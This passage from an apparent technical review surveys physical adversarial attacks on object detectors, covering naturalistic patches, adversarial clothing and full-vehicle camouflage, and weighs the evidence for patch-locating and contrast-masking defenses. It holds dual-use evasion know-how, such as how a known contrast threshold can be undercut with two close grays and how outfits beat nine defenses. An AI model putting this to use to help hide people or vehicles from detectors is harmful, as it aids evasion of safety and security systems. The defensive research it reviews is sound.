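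Wu, Wang and colleagues (2024), in *NAPGuard*, argue that a patch fools the model mainly through its fine detail. They base this on studies of faint changes to whole images and assume it holds for patches too. In their histograms, the patch of Thys and colleagues differs from clean images more at high frequencies than at low ones, while the GAN patch has high-frequency content similar to that of clean images. If so, a locator that relies on fine detail would find nothing unusual in the dog.

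The histograms cover one conventional attack and one naturalistic attack, which is a small basis for a general rule. Wu and colleagues also cite their locator's success as support. They trained it partly on sharpened images, in which the surroundings have as much fine detail as the patch. Its average AP for finding naturalistic patches was 91.0, compared with 52.1 for the same network without their methods. But its AP for finding the cloak, a conventional pattern, rose by almost as much, from 59.9 to 92.2. The training seems to help with patches in general, so the results are weak evidence of what sets natural-looking ones apart.

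Their comparison with earlier locators has a similar problem. Segment and Complete scored 0 on all three kinds of naturalistic patch, but it also scored 0 on T-SEA and the cloak.

Zheng and colleagues repeated the frequency analysis with five patches and found little difference in fine detail between the naturalistic and conventional ones. This weakens the first explanation but doesn't refute it, because the horizontal axis of their charts orders the waves by strength, although its ends are labelled "high frequency" and "low frequency". Ordering by strength roughly matches ordering by frequency in photographs, where fine detail is usually weaker. The two orderings would differ in a patch with strong fine detail, which is the case in dispute.

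Their own explanation is that naturalistic patches are far from the data that the locators learned from. To support it, they use the Fréchet inception distance (FID), a standard measure of how much two sets of images differ. An image classifier called Inception converts each image into a list of features. For each set, the method calculates the average list μ and the covariance matrix Σ, which records how the features vary together. The distance is

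$$\text{FID} = \|\mu_1 - \mu_2\|^2 + \operatorname{Tr}\!\big(\Sigma_1 + \Sigma_2 - 2(\Sigma_1\Sigma_2)^{1/2}\big)$$

where Tr adds up the diagonal of a matrix. With a single feature, this is the squared difference between the averages plus the squared difference between the standard deviations. If one set has an average of 0 and a standard deviation of 1, and the other has 3 and 2, the FID is 9 + 1 = 10. Two sets with the same average and covariance score 0.

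The table shows some of the scores, for patches optimized on two detectors.

| Patch | To clean images, Faster R-CNN | To the patch of Thys and colleagues, Faster R-CNN | To clean images, YOLOv2 | To the patch of Thys and colleagues, YOLOv2 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| T-SEA | 102 | 57 | 68 | 63 |
| Clothing texture | 127 | 68 | 199 | 142 |
| GAN dog | 159 | 149 | 100 | 97 |
| Diffusion dog | 156 | 152 | 198 | 196 |

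For Faster R-CNN, the conventional patches are close to one another and the dogs are far from them, as the explanation predicts. YOLOv2 provides better evidence because one conventional pattern, the clothing texture, is far from the others. Zheng and colleagues note that this texture also got past NAPGuard and Ad-YOLO. NAPGuard's AP was 47.5 against the texture and 72.9 against T-SEA. The texture doesn't look natural, so its distance from the other patches is a better explanation than its appearance for how it got past the detectors.

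FID can't settle the question, however, because it doesn't show which property makes two sets differ. A patch that looks like a dog could be far from a conventional patch because of its shape, colors or fine detail, all of which affect Inception's features. The scores also compare the patches with one another and with clean images, not with each locator's training images.

A dog patch that looks ordinary to a person can be farther from clean images than a conventional patch, as with the patches made for Faster R-CNN. A defense trained only on clean images should then detect the dogs more easily. As expected, NutNet's mask fit the GAN dog better than the conventional patch, but it fit the diffusion dog worse.

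NAPGuard's training data also fits this explanation poorly. It included two GAN dogs, and in the tests by Wu and colleagues NAPGuard located other GAN subjects well, with an AP of 98.9 for a songbird and 68.2 for a penguin. Yet in the later benchmark its overlap with the GAN dogs was only 10.6%, compared with 35.0% for the diffusion dogs, a kind that wasn't in its training set. Training on a subject and a method evidently doesn't ensure that NAPGuard will locate such patches well.

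### Retraining on dogs

Retraining on the varied patches that Zheng and colleagues collected also helped against the dog patches. Segment and Complete's AP rose from 70.0 to 76.9 against the GAN dog patch, and NAPGuard's rose from 71.4 to 85.7 against the diffusion dog patch. Ad-YOLO gained five to eight points on each.

Either explanation could account for the better scores after retraining, because a locator could learn about fine detail from the new examples as well as about dogs. A sharper test would change the subject and keep the fine detail constant, or the reverse.

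The retraining collection contained naturalistic patches made by the same two methods as those in the test images, and both methods had produced pictures of dogs. The cloak and the T-shirt tested the retrained defenses on new conventional patterns, but no test used a natural-looking patch with a new subject. An attacker using the diffusion method of Lin and colleagues can change the subject by typing a different description.

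## Patterns that cover the whole object

An adversarial image of a dog on the front of a T-shirt covers only part of the wearer, so a defense can find and erase it while leaving most of the person visible. When an adversarial texture covers the wearer's clothes, the more accurately a defense locates and masks the pattern, the less of the person remains visible to the detector.

### What a perfect mask leaves

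If the woman in the street scene wears the pattern as a shirt and trousers instead of carrying it on a board, a perfect mask covers most of her body. The detector then has to recognize a person from her head, hands and shoes and the outline of the masked area.

The certified defense *ObjectSeeker* excludes patterns that cover the whole object because, as Xiang and colleagues argue, not even a human could detect a completely invisible object. That is reasonable for a large board held in front of someone, but not for patterned clothes, because people can still see the wearer. The wearer becomes invisible only when the defense masks her, so an attacker can create the excluded case with an outfit.

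Covering the head can make adversarial clothing much more effective. In *Physically Realistic Sequence-Level Adversarial Clothing for Robust Human-Detection Evasion*, Zhou, Chan and colleagues (2025) tested patterned shirts, trousers and hats against the detector YOLOv3 in videos. With the shirt and trousers alone, YOLOv3 missed the wearer in 70.9% of simulated frames and 61.7% of filmed ones. Adding the hat raised these figures to 94.7% and 86.2%. The study tested no defenses, but the result suggests that a detector could still use a bare head to help find the person after a defense erases the clothes, unless the attacker also wears a patterned hat.

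Masking can also reduce detection accuracy when there is no attack. Zhang and colleagues rendered 3D figures in clothes with a random, harmless texture. Faster R-CNN scored an AP of 88.52 on them without a defense and 48.46 with Segment and Complete. FCOS, another detector, fell from 63.67 to 29.60. They don't explain the drop, but the segmenter may have misclassified the busy clothes as a patch and masked the wearer.

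### Why a larger pattern is harder to stop

Before turning to clothes, Zhang and colleagues tested how much patch size alone matters. They attacked a Faster R-CNN protected by feature norm clipping, which shortens unusually long feature vectors and needs no information about the patch's size. They enlarged the standard patch in steps until its side was 1.5 times as long. On a person whose box is twice as tall as it is wide, this increases the patch's share of the box from 10% to 22.5%. Every patch had 300 by 300 adjustable pixels, so the larger ones didn't give the attacker more pixels to optimize.

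At the standard patch size, clipping kept AP above 53 against every patch tested, compared with 37.30 for the undefended detector. As the patches grew, AP stayed above 60 against those made without knowledge of the defense but fell quickly against those optimized to get past it. At 1.5 times the standard side length, the defended detector did no better than the undefended detector against the strongest patch.

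The earlier toaster example suggests why. That patch held 9 of the feature map's 49 positions and needed about 4.5 points at each, and vectors that long are easy to clip. A pattern that controls 25 positions has to outweigh only the other 24, so it needs about one point at each. Ordinary positions contribute that much too, so the pattern has no unusually long vectors to clip.

Spreading a pattern over a whole outfit also strengthens attacks that were not designed for clothes. In *AdvTiles*, Wang, Long and colleagues (2026) repeated existing patches across a simulated shirt and trousers and measured the attack success rate (ASR), or how often YOLOv5 missed the wearer. The ASR of the patch by Thys and colleagues rose from 12.6% to 62.1%, and that of T-SEA from 41.2% to 94.6%. A random camouflage pattern reached 12.8%. The improvement comes partly from the larger area and partly because a repeated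 pattern, unlike a patch on the chest, stays visible when the wearer turns around.

### Clothes that pass for camouflage

An outfit covered in repeated patches is conspicuous, so Hu, Chu and colleagues (2023) based their attack, AdvCaT, on the blotchy camouflage print found on everyday clothes (*Physically Realizable Natural-Looking Clothing Textures Evade Person Detectors via 3D Modeling*).

The attacker picks a few camouflage colors and scatters control points for each of them over the fabric. A pixel usually takes the color of the points closest to it. For a pixel at position x, the weight and the probability of color i are

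$$w_i(x) = \sum_j \exp\!\left(-\frac{\|x-b_{ij}\|}{\alpha}\right), \qquad p_i(x) = \frac{w_i(x)}{\sum_k w_k(x)}$$

where b with the subscripts i and j is the position of the j-th point of color i, and α sets how sharp the borders are. If α is 1 and a pixel is 2 units from the only green point and 4 from the only brown one, the weights are 0.135 and 0.018, so the pixel is green with a probability of 88%. Picking a color at random has no usable derivative, so during training the method replaces the choice with a smooth approximation. The computer can then calculate how to move each point to lower the detector's score. Another term in the loss keeps the points apart so that the blotches don't become too small.

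Unlike a 3D-printed turtle, a shirt also creases and slides around on its wearer. AdvCaT renders a 3D figure in the clothes from many angles and randomly warps both the pattern and the figure during training. Real clothes made with the resulting pattern had an attack success rate of 85.94% against Faster R-CNN, compared with 19.27% for a pattern trained without the warping and zero for random camouflage.

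Hu and colleagues also asked 93 people to rate pictures of T-shirts from 1 (not natural at all) to 7. The AdvCaT shirt scored 4.89, well above the other adversarial designs. Two shirts with common textures scored 5.05 and 6.08.

How well AdvCaT works depends on the detector and the camera's elevation. A pattern made for Faster R-CNN had an ASR of 92.22% against the closely related Mask R-CNN but only 23.26% against YOLOv3. When Zhou and colleagues retested AdvCaT in simulation with cameras raised by 40 to 70 degrees, YOLOv3 missed the wearer in 40.8% of frames. Their own outfit did far better, and hid simulated wearers from four other detectors in at least 84% of frames.

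AdvTiles is a newer camouflage design by Wang and colleagues, a team that includes researchers from the Chinese Academy of Military Science. It assembles the print from 76 small tiles with matching edges and optimizes the tiles and their arrangement together. In simulation, its ASR against YOLOv5 was 97.5%, compared with 73.6% for AdvCaT, though the rate fell from 95.9% at three meters to 60.8% at nine. The printed clothes had an ASR above 90% from most angles. The team didn't test the design against any defense.

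Adding a thermal camera doesn't necessarily stop these attacks. In *Physical Adversarial Clothing Evades Visible-Thermal Detectors via Non-Overlapping RGB-T Pattern*, Zhu, Zeng and colleagues (2026) divided an outfit into squares 25 mm wide and either printed each one in color or covered it with aluminum film, which changes how it looks to a thermal camera. Against detectors that use both visible and thermal images, the average attack success rate was 99.6% in simulation and 71.0% with real clothes.

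### One outfit against nine defenses

To test existing defenses, Zhang and colleagues used AdvCaT's rendering method without its camouflage requirement, so they could optimize every pixel of the fabric. They also shifted the pattern slightly at random during training, because a printed shirt never sits on a body exactly as it does in the simulation.

Seven of the nine defenses appeared earlier: feature norm clipping, gradient smoothing, the entropy-window defense by Zhou, Gao and colleagues, Segment and Complete, patch-feature energy, Jedi and NAPGuard. The eighth, the universal defensive frame, puts a trained border around each image. The ninth was adversarial training, for which the researchers used an existing detector. It had been trained on images with faint changes to every pixel, at most 4 steps on the 255-step brightness scale, but never on adversarial clothes.

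In simulation, a texture made against the undefended Faster R-CNN cut its AP to 0.03. Eight of the nine defenses left AP at 8 or lower against this texture. The ninth, adversarial training, kept it at 62.65, but a texture optimized against the adversarially trained detector cut that to 5.97. This second texture was weaker against other defenses, and AP was 22.30 with clipping and 24.18 with Jedi.

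The researchers therefore optimized another texture against three detectors at once: the undefended one, the adversarially trained one and the one with clipping. They had this texture and the three single-target ones printed on fabric and sewn into shirts and trousers. The table shows the ASR of three of the outfits when people wore them in front of a camera, with Faster R-CNN as the detector.

| Defense | Outfit made against the undefended detector | Outfit made against adversarial training | Outfit made against three detectors |
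|---|---|---|---|
| None | 96.09 | 67.97 | 96.09 |
| Adversarial training | 5.47 | 76.56 | 64.84 |
| Entropy window | 25.00 | 50.78 | 69.53 |
| Universal defensive frame | 72.66 | 71.09 | 81.25 |
| Gradient smoothing | 28.12 | 78.91 | 82.81 |
| Jedi | 78.91 | 83.59 | 87.50 |
| Patch-feature energy | 92.19 | 65.62 | 94.53 |
| Segment and Complete | 96.09 | 67.97 | 96.09 |
| NAPGuard | 96.09 | 67.97 | 96.09 |
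| Feature norm clipping | 95.31 | 46.88 | 98.44 |

The outfit in the last column beat all nine defenses. Segment and Complete and NAPGuard scored the same as the undefended detector to two decimal places on every outfit, so they probably marked nothing on the real clothes.

The researchers optimized the last outfit against only two of the nine defenses. Gradient smoothing and the entropy window were not among those two, but they still failed against it. They had stopped about three quarters of the attacks with the first outfit. An attacker who targeted them directly could presumably do even better.

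In this small test, two people wore the clothes, one after the other, and turned in a circle about four meters from the camera. The researchers sampled evenly spaced video frames and drew the true bounding boxes by hand. The percentages are all multiples of 1/128, which suggests 128 frames in total. If so, clipping did worse than no defense by only three frames, which is no evidence that clipping does harm.

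Most defenses did best when the wearer stood side-on, probably because the camera then saw less of the pattern. From the front, the ASR was above 80% against every defense. Averaged over all angles, the ASR against most defenses fell as the wearer moved away from the camera, but it stayed above 20% for every defense at every distance. The adversarially trained detector did worse with distance, probably because it is poor at finding small objects.

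Some of the successes may be less complete than they sound, because the usual IoU cutoff of 0.5 can count a person as missed when the detector has drawn a box that is much too large. Such a box would still alert a guard. Hu and colleagues had shown this by testing AdvTexture, an earlier clothing pattern that repeats across the fabric, on Faster R-CNN in simulation. Its attack success rate was 99.98% at a cutoff of 0.5 but 21.73% at 0.1. The cutoff hardly mattered for AdvCaT. Zhang and colleagues reported results only at 0.5.

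The study also left out NutNet and PAD, which had the highest average scores in the benchmark by Zheng and colleagues, and its physical test used one detector.

### Masking strong contrasts at several scales

One defense against clothes covered in an adversarial pattern is the contrast masking in *Defending against Patch-Based and Texture-Based Adversarial Attacks with Spectral Decomposition*. It doesn't assume that the pattern has a particular size or shape. It measures contrast with the Haar wavelet, a method that compares neighboring pixels, shrinks the image and compares again.

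The defense converts the picture to gray, with brightness from 0 to 1, and divides it into blocks of 2 by 2 pixels. If the top row of a block is a, b and the bottom row is c, d, it calculates

$$A=\frac{a+b+c+d}{2},\quad D^h=\frac{b+d-a-c}{2},\quad D^v=\frac{c+d-a-b}{2},\quad D^d=\frac{a+d-b-c}{2}$$

The coefficient A measures the block's overall brightness. The other three, called detail coefficients, measure the change from left to right, from top to bottom and between the diagonals. The block's contrast is the square root of the sum of their squares. The defense averages this contrast over each block and its eight neighbors, and marks the block if the average is above 0.17.

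The averaging leaves many ordinary edges unmarked. Suppose a vertical edge with a contrast of 0.4 runs through one column of blocks, and the columns on either side are plain. The average is then 0.13, which is too low for the edge to be marked. A pattern that fills a whole area keeps its full value after averaging.

The A values form a new image, half as wide and half as tall, and the defense repeats the calculation on it for three levels, so it catches coarse patterns as well as fine ones. Because the formula for A divides the sum of four pixels by 2 instead of 4, brightness values double at each level. A plain area with a brightness of 0.5 becomes 1, then 2. The threshold has to double as well, to 0.34 and then 0.68.

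The defense catches a checkerboard of pure black and white one-pixel squares. In this pattern, a and d are 1 while b and c are 0, so the diagonal coefficient is (1 + 1 − 0 − 0)/2 = 1 and the other two are 0. The contrast is therefore 1, far above the threshold of 0.17. An attacker who knows the threshold can use two grays instead, 0.585 and 0.415. The diagonal coefficient is then (1.17 − 0.83)/2 = 0.17, and the pattern escapes because the defense marks only values above the threshold.

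| Checkerboard | Contrast at level 1 (threshold 0.17) | Contrast at level 2 (threshold 0.34) |
|---|---|---|
| One-pixel squares, black and white | 1 | 0 |
| One-pixel squares, two close grays | 0.17 | 0 |
| Two-pixel squares, black and white | 0 | 2 |
| Two-pixel squares, two close grays | 0 | 0.34 |

Level 1 misses the coarser board because every block there is a single color, but level 2 detects it. Neither level detects the two close grays. Each level can miss a pattern that another detects, so the final mask is the union of the masks from all three levels, enlarged to the size of the original picture. The defense then blurs everything inside the mask.

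This will often blur harmless clothing, which matters little because a person detector rarely needs the print on a shirt. Small figures are a bigger problem. At level 3, each block covers 8 by 8 pixels of the original image, so a distant person's outline can count as strong contrast, and the defense may blur the whole person.

To avoid this, the defense runs the detector on four copies of the picture, one unmasked and three masked with one, two and three levels. It then pools the boxes and deletes duplicates. Against the patch of Thys and colleagues, this raised AP from 78.91 with the three-level mask alone to 88.00. It also raised the time per image from 23 to 57 milliseconds. Pooling suits hiding attacks because the detector has to find the person in only one copy. But a false object made by an appearing attack also has to survive in only one copy, and one of the four is unmasked.

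### What adversarial training has to cover

The two-gray checkerboard itself is harmless, but an attacker can optimize a pattern within the same narrow range, and the earlier patch tests showed that such a pattern still fools an ordinary detector. The defense therefore runs its masked pictures through a detector adversarially trained against faint changes, much like the one in the clothing study. The mask is meant to remove strong patterns, and the training is meant to reduce the effect of weak ones.

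The paper supports this division with a proof that if an attacker changes each pixel by at most ε, no detail coefficient at level i can exceed 2^i × ε. Faint changes therefore produce small coefficients. The division also depends on small coefficients coming only from faint changes, but that is false. Brightening a whole shirt by 0.5 changes every pixel a lot but leaves the coefficients inside it at zero. So a pattern that escapes the mask may still lie well outside the detector's training data.

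The experiments are better evidence. When the researchers optimized patches against the adversarially trained detector, the patches had stronger contrast than ordinary image areas at all six levels of detail they measured. An attacker apparently needs strong contrast to beat the training, and the mask removes strong contrast. The table shows AP for Faster R-CNN against simulated clothes, with each attack optimized against the defense in its row.

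| Defense | AdvTexture | AdvCaT |
|---|---|---|
| None | 0.21 | 0.32 |
| Contrast masking alone | 15.86 | 4.71 |
| Adversarial training alone | 29.08 | 39.59 |
| Gradient smoothing and adversarial training | 44.63 | 44.10 |
| Contrast masking and adversarial training | 70.08 | 54.64 |

Neither part works well alone against clothes, but the combination does far better. The gain is smaller for AdvCaT, probably because its few muted colors limit its contrast, leaving less for the mask to remove. The results also depend on the detector. With FCOS, the combination scored 66.60 against AdvTexture but only 31.77 against AdvCaT. With YOLOv8, it scored 53.07 against AdvCaT, barely above the 51.42 of adversarial training alone, while gradient smoothing scored 60.42. The adversarially trained YOLOv8 was also weak on clean images, scoring about 66.

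Better training can provide much of the protection without a mask. In *PBCAT*, Li, Zhu and colleagues (2025) trained Faster R-CNN on images that combined faint changes everywhere with small, stronger patches in the spots where the detector was most sensitive. The detector reached an AP of 60.2 against AdvTexture and 56.4 against AdvCaT. Doubling the side length of the training patches made it much worse against AdvTexture, possibly because the patches then hid the objects it was supposed to learn.

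Much of this evidence comes from one laboratory. Xiaolin Hu of Tsinghua University is an author of AdvCaT and PBCAT, as well as the study of nine defenses and the contrast-masking defense. The group knows these attacks well, but outside researchers have not yet confirmed that the new defenses work.

The physical evidence for the combined defense is thinner than the simulated results. The researchers tested it on existing clothes, AdvTexture and AdvCaT, which were designed to fool an undefended Faster R-CNN. For each pattern, they took 192 frames from the designers' videos of three people wearing the outfit indoors and outdoors. The combined defense scored an AP of 100 on both patterns, but adversarial training alone scored 99.01 and 100, so masking could add almost nothing. The test also resembles the easiest case in the clothing study, where adversarial training held the ASR to 5.47%. When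 the attackers in that study made an outfit to beat adversarial training, it succeeded 76.56% of the time.

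## Full-vehicle camouflage from simulator to real car

An adversarial outfit takes a few meters of printed fabric, but wrapping a whole car in printed film is slow and expensive. Researchers have therefore tested full-coverage camouflage, an adversarial texture on a vehicle's painted surface, mostly in simulators and on model cars. In 2026 one group wrapped a real car, and the camouflage hid it far less often than it had in simulation.

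### How to compute a texture for a whole vehicle

To optimize a flat patch, the attacker only needs software that pastes it onto photographs. A car also needs a 3D model, made up of a mesh (the car's shape as a net of small triangles) and a texture (a flat image that wraps around the mesh like paint). A program called a renderer turns the model into a picture from a chosen camera position. The attacker lays the rendered car over a background scene and runs the detector on the result. In outline, the attacker looks for the texture

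$$T^* = \arg\min_{T}\; \mathbb{E}_{c}\Big[\mathcal{L}\big(f\big(m_c\,R(M,T,c) + (1-m_c)\,B_c\big)\big)\Big]$$

M is the mesh, T is the texture, and c is a set of conditions, such as the lighting and the camera's direction, height and distance. R renders the car under those conditions. The mask m is 1 where the car is and 0 elsewhere, so the background B fills the rest of the picture. The loss 𝓛 is the score the detector f gives the car, and 𝔼 averages it over thousands of views.

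The computer then works backward from the score to each point of the texture. Suppose the score rises by 0.02 when a pixel on the door brightens by 0.1. If the door is in shade and reflects half as much light, brightening the texture there by 0.1 brightens the pixel by only 0.05, so the score rises by 0.01. The computer therefore darkens that point a little to lower the score, then moves on to the next view.

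This requires a renderer with usable derivatives. Game engines produce realistic shadows and reflections but don't provide such derivatives. Differentiable renderers do, but they simplify the physics of light, so their images look less like photographs. Much of the work on vehicles has tried to combine realistic images with usable derivatives. *In-the-Wild Camouflage Attack on Vehicle Detectors through Controllable Image Editing* uses image editing instead of a renderer, but its method ignores the paint's material.

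### From CAMOU to relightable scenes

*CAMOU* (2018) worked around the missing derivatives by training a neural network to imitate both the simulator and the detector. It alternated between improving this network and searching for the pattern with the lowest predicted score. The method depended on the accuracy of these predictions, because the network never rendered the car.

Wang, Jiang and colleagues (2021), in *FCA*, switched to a differentiable renderer and optimized the whole surface except the glass, tires and lights. An earlier attack, DAS, had covered only the roof, hood and doors and weakened whenever those panels were out of view. FCA's loss lowers the objectness, the score for "car" and the overlap between the detector's box and the true one. The attack targeted YOLOv3, and its texture transferred to other detectors. In the CARLA driving simulator, it cut the share of cars that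 YOLOv5 detected from 92% to 32%.

FCA's renderer draws the car separately from the background, so shadows and reflections don't match the scene. To fix this, Suryanto, Kim and colleagues (2022), in *DTA*, trained a network that takes a realistic simulator picture of a car in one flat color and predicts how the same picture would look with the car in another color, including the shadows. Because the network is differentiable, the attacker can optimize a pattern through it. The pattern is a mosaic of 16 by 16 colored squares, repeated over the car.

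Much of DTA's effect came from covering the car in a mosaic, even a random one. In the simulator, the detector EfficientDet-D0 had an AP of 98 on the normal car, 62 with a random mosaic and 34 with the optimized one. YOLOv4's AP was 99, 89 and 76 in the same three cases.

The same group's *ACTIVE* (Suryanto, Kim and colleagues, 2023) fits one texture to many vehicles. It projects the pattern onto the car from three directions, so the pattern doesn't depend on one car's surface map. Its loss lowers the detector's score for every class, since a car mistaken for a truck is still detected. Another term pulls the colors toward those most common in the background. When the group moved FCA's camouflaged car into the game engine Unreal Engine 4, the detector recognized it normally again, apparently because the texture relied on the renderer used to optimize it. *RAUCA* (2024) then added lighting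 and weather to the renderer.

*Physical Adversarial Camouflage through Gradient Calibration and Regularization* (Liang, Liang and colleagues, 2025) changes how the texture is optimized. A car at 15 meters fills about a ninth as many pixels as at five, so a distant view updates only scattered points of the texture. The method copies each update to nearby points. It also handles views whose updates conflict. Suppose the hardest view's update to two texture points is (2, 0) and another view's is (−1, 1). The plain average is (0.5, 0.5). The method first removes the part of the second update that opposes the first, leaving (0, 1), so the average becomes (1, 0.5) and the second view no longer cancels part of the hardest view's update.

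One study compared full-vehicle camouflage methods in the CARLA simulator, using YOLOv3 as the detector. YOLOv3's average precision (AP) was 90 on the plain car, 54 with DTA, 53 with FCA, 32 with ACTIVE, 13 with RAUCA and 2 with the study's own texture. In simulation, the best full-coverage camouflage now hides a car almost completely from this detector.

PAV-Camou, the attack Liu, Yan and colleagues (2025) present in *Crafting Physical Adversarial Examples by Combining Differentiable and Physically Based Renders*, uses a differentiable renderer for the patterned panels and a realistic one for everything else. They also flattened the car's surface with as little stretching as possible, so that printed sheets would fit the panels. In tests on a model car, Faster R-CNN found the car in 9.1% of video frames with the flattening step and 45.5% without it.

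The most recent method, *R-PGA* (Lou, Liang and colleagues, 2026), starts from photographs instead of a simulator. It uses 3D Gaussian splatting, which represents a scene as many soft colored blobs fitted to pictures of it. In ordinary splatting, each blob can have a different color from each direction, so an optimizer can give the same door a different pattern for every viewpoint, which nobody could paint. R-PGA stores the paint's color, roughness and metallic sheen separately from the light, so it can relight the car during training without changing its paint.

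R-PGA also trains on the conditions in which the texture does worst. This helps because an average can hide failures. With a detection cutoff of 0.5, a texture that leaves the car's score at 0.1 in nine views and 0.9 in a tenth averages 0.18, but the detector finds the car in the tenth view. A texture that leaves the score at 0.25 in every view has a worse average, but the detector never finds the car.

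### What the model cars showed

CAMOU used a simulator, while the later methods included some testing on physical objects. The table gives results from four of those tests. The FCA and PAV-Camou scores are the percentage of photographs or frames in which the detector found the car, and the DTA and R-PGA scores are AP.

| Method | Physical test | Detector | Plain car | Camouflaged car |
|---|---|---|---|---|
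| FCA | Toy car, 144 photographs | YOLOv5 | 100 | 65 |
| FCA | Toy car, 144 photographs | Faster R-CNN | 89 | 24 |
| DTA | 3D-printed Tesla, 1:10 | EfficientDet-D0 | 94 | 34 |
| DTA | 3D-printed Tesla, 1:10 | YOLOv4 | 96 | 61 |
| PAV-Camou | Chevrolet Impala, 1:20 | Faster R-CNN | 82 | 9 |
| PAV-Camou | Chevrolet Impala, 1:20 | SSD | 84 | 71 |
| R-PGA | Model car, 1:24 | YOLOv3 | 91 | 28 |

These are substantial effects, but a model car avoids much of the difficulty of camouflaging a real one. At 1:24 scale, a car is less than 20 cm long, so an ordinary printer can print its camouflage. Lou and colleagues photographed theirs from 20 to 50 cm away, equivalent to roughly 5 to 12 meters from a real car. Even so, R-PGA's camouflage was less effective on the model, with YOLOv3's AP at 28, compared with about 2 in simulation.

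Attacks also tend to look weaker when other researchers repeat them. Lou and colleagues tested DTA on their model and measured an AP of 83, compared with 91 for the plain car. ACTIVE was much more effective, with an AP of 33. When Liu and colleagues printed FCA's texture for their Impala, SSD detected the car slightly more often than the plain one.

### The wrapped Peugeot

Di, Cai and colleagues (2026) describe their experiment in *Does Adversarial Camouflage Really Work on Real Objects?* as the first to measure full-coverage camouflage on a real car. They used an existing texture, optimized against YOLOv3 for a different car, on a Peugeot 307 sedan.

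They first had to adapt the texture. They matched the hood, doors, roof and trunk of the two cars, rotated and scaled the pattern separately for each part, and blended the seams. They then enlarged the texture with a neural network that sharpens low-resolution images, because the earlier version had been sized for a 1:24 model. Finally, they checked whether the printer could produce its colors and applied it as matte film to reduce glare.

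The 394 photographs show the car with and without the film. Di and colleagues turned the car to face north, south, east and west, walked around it at two distances, and also took pictures from a rooftop about two stories up. They ran six detectors trained on COCO and counted the car as missed if its score was below 0.25.

| Detector | AP, plain car | AP, wrapped car | Miss rate, plain car (%) | Miss rate, wrapped car (%) |
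|---|---|---|---|---|
| YOLOv5 | 98.80 | 94.06 | 3.87 | 17.00 |
| YOLOv8 | 98.67 | 95.93 | 4.66 | 10.50 |
| YOLO11 | 99.04 | 97.21 | 4.39 | 7.35 |
| RT-DETR | 99.50 | 98.43 | 0.00 | 2.50 |
| SSD | 99.50 | 98.50 | 14.10 | 12.70 |
| Faster R-CNN | 97.40 | 92.00 | 13.60 | 10.40 |

YOLOv5, the closest of these to the detector that the texture was made for, did worst but still found the wrapped car in 83% of cases. Newer YOLO models were harder to fool, and RT-DETR, a transformer, missed very little. Some successful attacks hid the car completely, while others made the detector report a vase, a skateboard or a suitcase. In one failed attack, the detector's score only dropped from 0.90 to 0.74.

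SSD and Faster R-CNN missed the wrapped car less often than the plain one. Di and colleagues took the two sets of photographs about a week apart, because the film had to be printed and fitted, so the light and camera positions differed. If those differences can lower a miss rate by three points, they could also explain the increases for YOLO11 and RT-DETR, which were no larger. The increase for YOLOv5 is too large to explain this way, and the one for YOLOv8 probably is too.

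### Why the simulation promised more

Di and colleagues ran three of the detectors both in simulation and on a scale model. The table shows their miss rates in percent, for the plain car and then for the camouflaged one.

| Setting | YOLOv5 | YOLOv8 | RT-DETR |
|---|---|---|---|
| Simulation | 28.78 → 59.50 | 29.20 → 63.20 | 13.09 → 63.27 |
| Scale model | 31.56 → 19.84 | 39.66 → 47.29 | 32.78 → 62.78 |
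| Real car | 3.87 → 17.00 | 4.66 → 10.50 | 0.00 → 2.50 |

Without camouflage, YOLOv5 missed 29% of the simulated cars and 4% of the real ones, so the simulated pictures were harder to begin with. A fairer comparison counts only the cars that each detector would have found without camouflage. By that measure, the camouflage hid 43% of the simulated cars and 14% of the real ones from YOLOv5, and 58% and 2.5% from RT-DETR.

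The scale-model results don't fall neatly between those from the simulator and the real car. YOLOv5 detected the camouflaged model more often than the plain one, but the share of its boxes that were correct fell from 97% to 45%, evidently because it also reported many objects that weren't there. RT-DETR behaved almost as it had in simulation. A model car therefore seems a poor guide to results at full size.

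The real-car test doesn't put an upper limit on the threat either. Cutting, stretching and enlarging the texture must destroy some of the optimized pattern, and the attack also had to transfer to detectors it had never seen. An attacker with a 3D model of the Peugeot and a copy of YOLOv5 could probably do better, as could one who used R-PGA's relighting, though nobody appears to have tried the latter on a real car.

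Di and colleagues took another 200 photographs of the wrapped car between late afternoon and dusk. YOLOv5 missed the car in 7.6% of them, Faster R-CNN in 0.5% and SSD in none. They conclude that poor light weakens the attack by hiding the fine detail of the texture. But they report no evening results for the plain car, and SSD and Faster R-CNN had missed the plain car about 14% of the time by day, so the evening photographs were probably easier for some other reason too. Lou and colleagues' tests on a model car support the explanation better. In low light, AP rose from 24 to 40 with ACTIVE's texture and from 18 to 36 with R-PGA's.

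In the 26 drone photographs, YOLOv5 labeled the car "snowboard", YOLOv9 and DETR labeled it "cell phone", and Faster R-CNN labeled it "bottle". Di and colleagues point out that a camera overhead captures mostly the patterned roof, not the wheels or grille. They don't report how often these errors occurred, and a plain car seen from above can also confuse these detectors. Liu and colleagues found that a detector used in earlier studies always labeled a car seen from the top as a cell phone, apparently without any camouflage. Liang and colleagues measured an AP of 45 for a plain car when the camera looked down at 60 degrees, compared with more than 96 at angles up to 30 degrees. The errors in the drone photographs may be due as much to COCO, which contains few cars seen from above, as to the film.

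### What a locator would see

A literature search found no test of a patch-locating defense on full-coverage vehicle camouflage. In the nearest experiment, Liu and colleagues tested five defenses for Faster R-CNN in simulation. The attack success rate was 89.8% with no defense, 75.6% with adversarial training, 81.4% with feature norm clipping, 85.2% with smoothing (blurring the image), 87.0% with feature squeezing (simplifying the image), and 89.9% with a method based on blanking out squares. Only clipping was designed for patches, and it doesn't produce a mask. Liu and colleagues apparently used the texture made for the undefended detector, so an attacker who knew the defense would probably do better.

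A locator's performance would depend partly on how much fine detail reaches the camera. Suppose that at five meters each pixel covers one centimeter of a car door, and that the film has a checkerboard of one-centimeter squares with brightnesses of 0.2 and 0.8. Neighboring pixels then differ by 0.6, which a gradient-based locator would easily detect. At ten meters, each pixel covers two light and two dark squares, so every pixel has a brightness of 0.5. Both the locator and the detector then receive a plain gray door, and the pattern can't hide the car. If the squares are four centimeters wide, each still fills four pixels at ten meters, and both the locator and the detector receive the pattern at full contrast.

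The simulator results suggest that attacks often don't need fine detail, so a pattern too blurred for a defender to find may still work. Smoothing the whole image lowered PAV-Camou's success rate by less than five points. DTA's pattern has only 16 squares to a side. When Wang and colleagues removed the smoothness penalty from FCA's loss, the success rate rose by less than 1.5 points on each of four detectors, so the penalty had barely weakened the attack. Coarse blotches of color seem to account for much of the attacks' effect, and they score low on the measures that gradient smoothing and Jedi use. Blur alone therefore probably doesn't explain the weak result on the Peugeot. The change of car, the printed colors and the newer detectors may matter as much.

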